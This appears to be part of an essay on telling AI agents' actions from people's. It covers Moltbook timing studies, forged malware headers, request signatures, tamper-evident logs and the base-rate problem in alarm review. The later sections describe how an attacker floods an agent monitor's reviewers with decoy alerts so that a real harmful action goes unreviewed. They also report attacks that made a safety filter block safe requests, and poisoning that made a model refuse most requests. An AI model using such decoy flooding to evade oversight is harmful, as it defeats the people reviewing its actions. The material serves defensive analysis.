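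The study also traced six themes that had made headlines, such as the crustacean religion, to the accounts that first posted about them. None of these accounts was clearly autonomous, which Li takes as strong evidence that people had staged the drama. But two of the accounts couldn't be classified by their timing, and four accounts drawn at random from the classified ones would have had about an even chance of including no autonomous account.

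The larger difficulty is that automated accounts can be irregular too. *Autoreflection* (2026), a study of Moltbook agents that wrote about their own workings, lists innocent causes in a brief comment on Li's method. Another user may mention the agent and wake it early, a failed request may make it try again, or the owner's laptop may shut down. An agent can also wake on time and decide not to post. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 100 of Moltbook's most active long-running accounts and found irregular timing in 99 of them. Yet the accounts were plainly automated, with typical gaps of under four minutes, and one performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. This analysis counted comments as well as posts, while Li counted only posts, so the two results don't directly conflict. But if most automated accounts are irregular, irregular timing has a likelihood ratio close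 to 1 and can't show that a person was involved.

Li had no accounts whose true status was known, and validated the labels mainly by using an unplanned shutdown. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, according to Li, and reset every token. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7 percent were irregular, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li concludes that the agents people were directing came back first. But the study also reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2 percent before the shutdown to 47.9 percent in the three days after it, and attributes this to scheduled agents resuming before people did, which contradicts the first explanation. The token reset meant that someone had to log each agent in again, whether or not it ran on a schedule.

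An outage can also distort the measure. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, except for one 48-hour gap while the forum is down. Over 21 intervals, including the gap, its coefficient of variation is about 1.5, so the agent would be classed as human-influenced unless the calculation leaves out the gap.

Li's evidence of coordination is more convincing. Four accounts wrote 32 percent of the comments in the first part of the study. On the 877 posts where more than one of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Independent accounts would be very unlikely to comment this close together on that many posts, so one operator or script probably controlled all four. The timing doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote the comments.

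### Faking a rhythm

Researchers who look for bots on ordinary social networks have long used timing in the opposite way, because a machine-like rhythm exposes an account posing as a person. To pass as a person, an agent must erase that rhythm. It can easily add irregular delays, but it must also slow down to a speed a person could manage, and so loses much of the benefit of automation.

A person who wants to pass as an agent has to plant the rhythm instead. Li argues that this is difficult because posting every four hours takes sustained effort, but concedes that an operator could schedule prompts. Someone could also write a week of posts in an afternoon and let a timer release them. *Autoreflection* argues that regular timing can settle the matter, since nobody would post on the minute, day and night, for a week. Such timing is good evidence that a program sent the posts, but a person could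 still have written them.

*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) limits its conclusions to text that looked as if an agent had written it, because the study hadn't checked that all the Moltbook accounts it covered were non-human.

### A planted culprit

Investigators of computer attacks face forged evidence of who acted even when no AI is involved. In February 2018, the Olympic Destroyer malware temporarily paralysed computer systems before the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018) describes evidence planted in the malware to mislead investigators.

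The evidence was in a Rich header, a block of data that Microsoft's development tools write into most programs they build. It lists the tools that produced the program's parts and how many parts each produced. *The devil's in the Rich header*, a post on Kaspersky's research blog Securelist, reports that the file-wiping component had exactly the same header as earlier malware from Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. The two also deleted files in a similar way. An investigator could reasonably have concluded that the same people built both.

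Kaspersky's analysts then found that the header didn't match the program that contained it. The header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft tool from the 1990s. But the program referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when that tool came out, and its start-up code came from Visual Studio 2010. When the analysts built a nearly identical program with the 2010 version, it had a completely different header. They concluded that the attackers had copied the header from the Lazarus malware. They also found another version of the wiper with a header that looked genuine. If its timestamp is accurate, the attackers built it less than two hours after the attack began, and probably forgot to add the fake header in their hurry.

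The attackers used a header that pointed to Lazarus but didn't match their program, because a matching header wouldn't have pointed to anyone. Someone who copies a watermark onto a picture it doesn't describe has a similar problem. The attackers could have avoided the mismatch by building the wiper with the same old tools as Lazarus, but many programmers use those tools, so sharing them is weaker evidence of a link than an exact copy of the header.

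Discovering the forgery ruled out one clue but didn't identify the attackers. SecurityWeek reported that other features of the malware pointed to a hacking group that many believe the Russian government sponsors, and that another company had found links to China. The British government blamed Russia in October 2020, in a statement that CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* cites. The planted header didn't strictly clear Lazarus, because the group could have copied its own header badly to look framed, though that seems far-fetched.

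### Names and keys

A program usually identifies itself to a website with a user-agent string, a short text sent with each request. The sender can write anything there. An agent can pass as a person by giving the name of an ordinary browser. It can also give the name of a well-known company's crawler, so that the owner of a site it overloads blames that company.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes replacing this unsupported claim with a signature. The protocol is part of Web Bot Auth, an effort that Meunier (2025) announced to internet engineers in May 2025.

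1. The organisation that runs an agent publishes its public keys in a directory at a standard web address.
2. The agent signs parts of each request with the matching private key and adds a Signature-Agent header, which tells the website where to find the directory.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature.

The protocol was still a draft in August 2026. It replaced *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture*, a draft from March that had no formal standing as an internet standard.

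A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed those parts of the request. This helps stop others from misusing a company's name, as long as the company keeps its key safe. It does much less to stop an agent from passing as a person, because the agent can leave its requests unsigned. People's browsers don't sign their requests either, so a website can infer almost nothing from a missing signature.

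A signature also can't show whether the key's holder is a machine. Rheingold (2026) quotes the phrase "the key is the citizen" from the front page of a forum for AI agents that has no accounts or logins. The same page tells human visitors that nothing stops them from posting by hand. Posts made that way would still have valid signatures.

Signing would still have limited the damage on Moltbook. Its agents identified themselves with tokens, which work like passwords, and the platform's database held a copy of each one. With signatures, the database would have needed only the public keys, which a thief can't use to sign anything. If the agents had also signed the text of each post, the post Wiz edited would no longer have matched its signature.

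### What a log can prove

Websites see only the requests that reach them, but whoever runs an agent can log everything it does. To make later changes to the log visible, the software can link the entries in a hash chain. It computes a hash for each new entry from that entry and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

where H is the hash function. Changing entry 200 changes its hash and every later one. An intruder who controls the machine could recompute all of them, so the operator has to keep copies of recent hashes somewhere the intruder can't reach. Anyone can then check whether the log still leads to the same values. Such a log is called append-only because people can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without breaking the match.

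In the late 1990s, the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey designed a log for machines that an intruder might take over. The machine uses a secret key to compute an authentication code for each entry. It then derives the next key and deletes the old one:

keyᵢ₊₁ = H(keyᵢ)

A second, trusted machine holds the first key and can derive all the others to check the codes. An intruder who takes over at entry 500 finds key 500 but can't work backwards to key 499, so they can't alter the first 499 entries without being detected. They can write false entries from then on. They could also delete the last 20 entries to make it look as if the machine had crashed. The remaining entries would still form a valid chain, so the trusted machine needs regular reports of the log's expected length.

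A log of this kind shows what the software recorded and in what order, and that nobody has altered the record since. It doesn't show whether the entries were true when they were recorded. If an agent acts through a channel that the software doesn't record, those actions will be missing from the log even if nobody has tampered with it.

### Alarms about harmful actions

Even an operator who knows for certain that the agent issued a command still has to decide whether it was harmful. Monitors raise false alarms about this, and computer security researchers worked out long ago why even a small rate of them is a problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so the probability P(I) that a record belongs to an intrusion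 is 20 in a million. If the monitor flags a share d of those records and a share f of the innocent ones, then

P(intrusion | alarm) = P(I) · d / (P(I) · d + (1 − P(I)) · f)

If the monitor catches everything (d = 1), about two thirds of its alarms are genuine at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, but only about 2 percent are at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Raising d hardly helps, because innocent records far outnumber the others. Axelsson expected a security officer who received mostly false alarms to learn to ignore them all.

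Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, considered an attacker who causes false alarms on purpose. Many monitors of the time compared network traffic with a published list of patterns found in known attacks. The researchers built a tool that sent harmless traffic matching almost every pattern on the list of one such monitor, Snort, and described several uses for the resulting false alarms.

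- An attacker can hide a real attack among them.
- Traffic with a false sender's address can make an innocent party look like the attacker.
- A large number of planted alarms can discredit everything the monitor reports. This resembles the liar's dividend, because someone whom a genuine alarm incriminates can point to all the false ones.
- Staff who have repeatedly investigated the same harmless activity may start to filter it out, and the attacker can then use that activity in a real attack.

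The method had limits. Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer (2003), in *An Experience Developing an IDS Stimulator for the Black-Box Testing*, found that a public tool of this kind, Snot, correctly triggered only 528 of 1,212 patterns in a newer version of Snort. They built a better tool to test monitors before attackers did.

### A thousand reviews a day

Monitors for AI agents also depend on people to review what they flag. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), how many cases reviewers can handle determines how many false positives an operator can allow. The operator then sets the monitor's threshold using ordinary, harmless activity. For example, an operator with 50,000 ordinary tasks a day and enough staff to review 1,000 alerts a day could let the monitor flag 2 percent of the tasks.

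Suppose that 10 of those 1,000 natural alerts are real incidents and that staff recognise every incident they review. An attacker now causes another 9,000 alerts a day by giving agents harmless tasks that the monitor flags as dangerous. The false positive rate on ordinary tasks hasn't changed, so testing the monitor would reveal no problem, but the staff can review only a tenth of the alerts. The next table compares some possible responses.

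| Situation | Alerts left to review | Alerts reviewed | Incidents found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No induced alerts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 9,000 induced alerts, staff choose at random | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| A filter removes 90% of induced alerts and 10% of natural ones | 1,800 | 1,000 | 5 |
| A filter removes 99% of induced alerts and 10% of natural ones | 990 | 990 | 9 |
| A rule hides everything that resembles the induced alerts, including the 10 incidents | 990 | 990 | 0 |

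With random review, an attacker trying to hide one particular action has a 90 percent chance of getting it past the staff that day. A filter has to be very good to restore most of the protection. A simple rule is dangerous, as the last row shows, because an attacker who can predict it can make the real attack resemble the decoys.

Reviewing alerts in order of arrival would only delay the problem. After one day of induced alerts, 9,000 would be waiting. Even if the attacker then stopped, the usual 1,000 a day would take up all the staff's time, so the backlog would never shrink. An operator therefore needs spare capacity to recover from even a short attack.

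Real reviewers would probably do worse than the table suggests, because they get tired. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that overloaded analysts suppress whole classes of alerts, skim them by severity or rely too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign. Asking a person to check more actions can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulated a tiring reviewer who approves or rejects an agent's actions. A cautious policy that sent 88 percent of routine actions for review made it easy for an attacker to exhaust the reviewer. A policy that sent 26 percent kept the reviewer alert for longer, though a large enough flood eventually overwhelmed that policy too.

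A flood of alerts is harder to recognise when it comes from many agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which 20 agents each cause four to six borderline alerts an hour. No single agent looks unusual, but together they produce 80 to 120 alerts an hour. If the monitor treats each agent separately, the staff may not notice that the alerts have a common cause.

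### Induced false positives in language models

Experiments on safety filters show that an attacker can make harmless activity look dangerous to a language model. Such a filter reads a user's request and blocks it if it seems unsafe. Attackers usually try to get harmful requests past the filter. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) instead tried to get users' safe requests blocked by adding a short, harmless-looking text to them. The most effective texts caused Llama Guard 3, a filter that anyone can download and study, to block more than 97 percent of safe requests. The researchers also corrupted a ChatGPT model's training so that it refused 78 percent of users' requests.

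To use the first method, an attacker has to get the text into someone else's requests, for instance by tampering with the template that the victim's software adds to each one. The second requires access to the model's training. The immediate damage is that people can't use the service. But if the filter also reports blocked requests to staff, the victim will seem to be making repeated unsafe requests. The attacker has then planted evidence against the victim and given staff more to review.

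These results concern filters that read requests, and monitors that judge an agent's actions may be harder or easier to trigger. The main remedy Patton and colleagues proposed could help with both. Their monitor would check whether suspicious traffic belonged to a real connection, instead of judging each piece by itself. Similarly, an agent monitor could check whether the agent ran a dangerous-looking command or only read it on a web page. This would remove many decoys, although an attacker could respond by getting the agent to take actions that look dangerous but do no harm.

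### How far the comparison with images holds

Unlike an image examiner, a company that runs its own agent can record every command as the agent issues it and save a copy of each file before the agent changes it. The company can save these copies automatically, whereas Alice and the photographer could defend themselves only if they had thought to keep their originals. It also knows how often the monitor flags the company's ordinary work. Nobody has a comparable error rate for a detector on the photographs that people will dispute.

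The company can also replay events. If the log contains a command that supposedly deleted 40,000 customer records, an investigator can restore the previous day's database on a separate machine, rerun the command and see whether the same records disappear. This tests what the command does, but it is less useful for finding out why the agent issued it, because a model's output is usually partly random and the web pages the agent read may have changed.

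An investigator who suspects that someone planted text to set off the monitor can also remove that text from a copy of the record and run the monitor again. If the alert disappears, the text caused it, but the investigator still has to judge whether the text was a decoy or part of a real attack.

Despite these advantages, the agent writes part of the log itself. The log contains the agent's messages, its reasons for acting and its summaries of finished work, along with emails and web pages that outsiders wrote. Like a signed record, the log preserves this content without verifying it. If the agent wrote "I made a backup first", the log proves only that it wrote the sentence. A separate entry for the backup command, together with the file it created, is much better evidence that the backup was made. A useful log therefore shows who or what produced each entry, and the agent must not be able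 to write to the parts that the recording software produces.

Whether an action was harmful also depends on facts outside the log. The same deletion can be routine maintenance or sabotage, depending on what the manager asked for and what the agent had permission to do. If the manager gave the instruction in an unrecorded conversation, even a complete record of the agent's commands won't show which it was. By contrast, whether a picture came from a camera or a generator doesn't depend on what anyone wanted.

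The operator's advantages don't extend to outsiders. The owner of a website visited by someone else's agent sees only requests, and Moltbook's readers saw only posts, so both are in much the same position as an image examiner with a stranger's file. A customer whose records have disappeared has to rely on the company's log, and the company may prefer to blame its agent for an employee's mistake, or to blame an intruder for the agent's mistake. If the company regularly deposits the log's latest hash with an independent party, the customer can at least check that nobody rewrote the entries after the dispute began.
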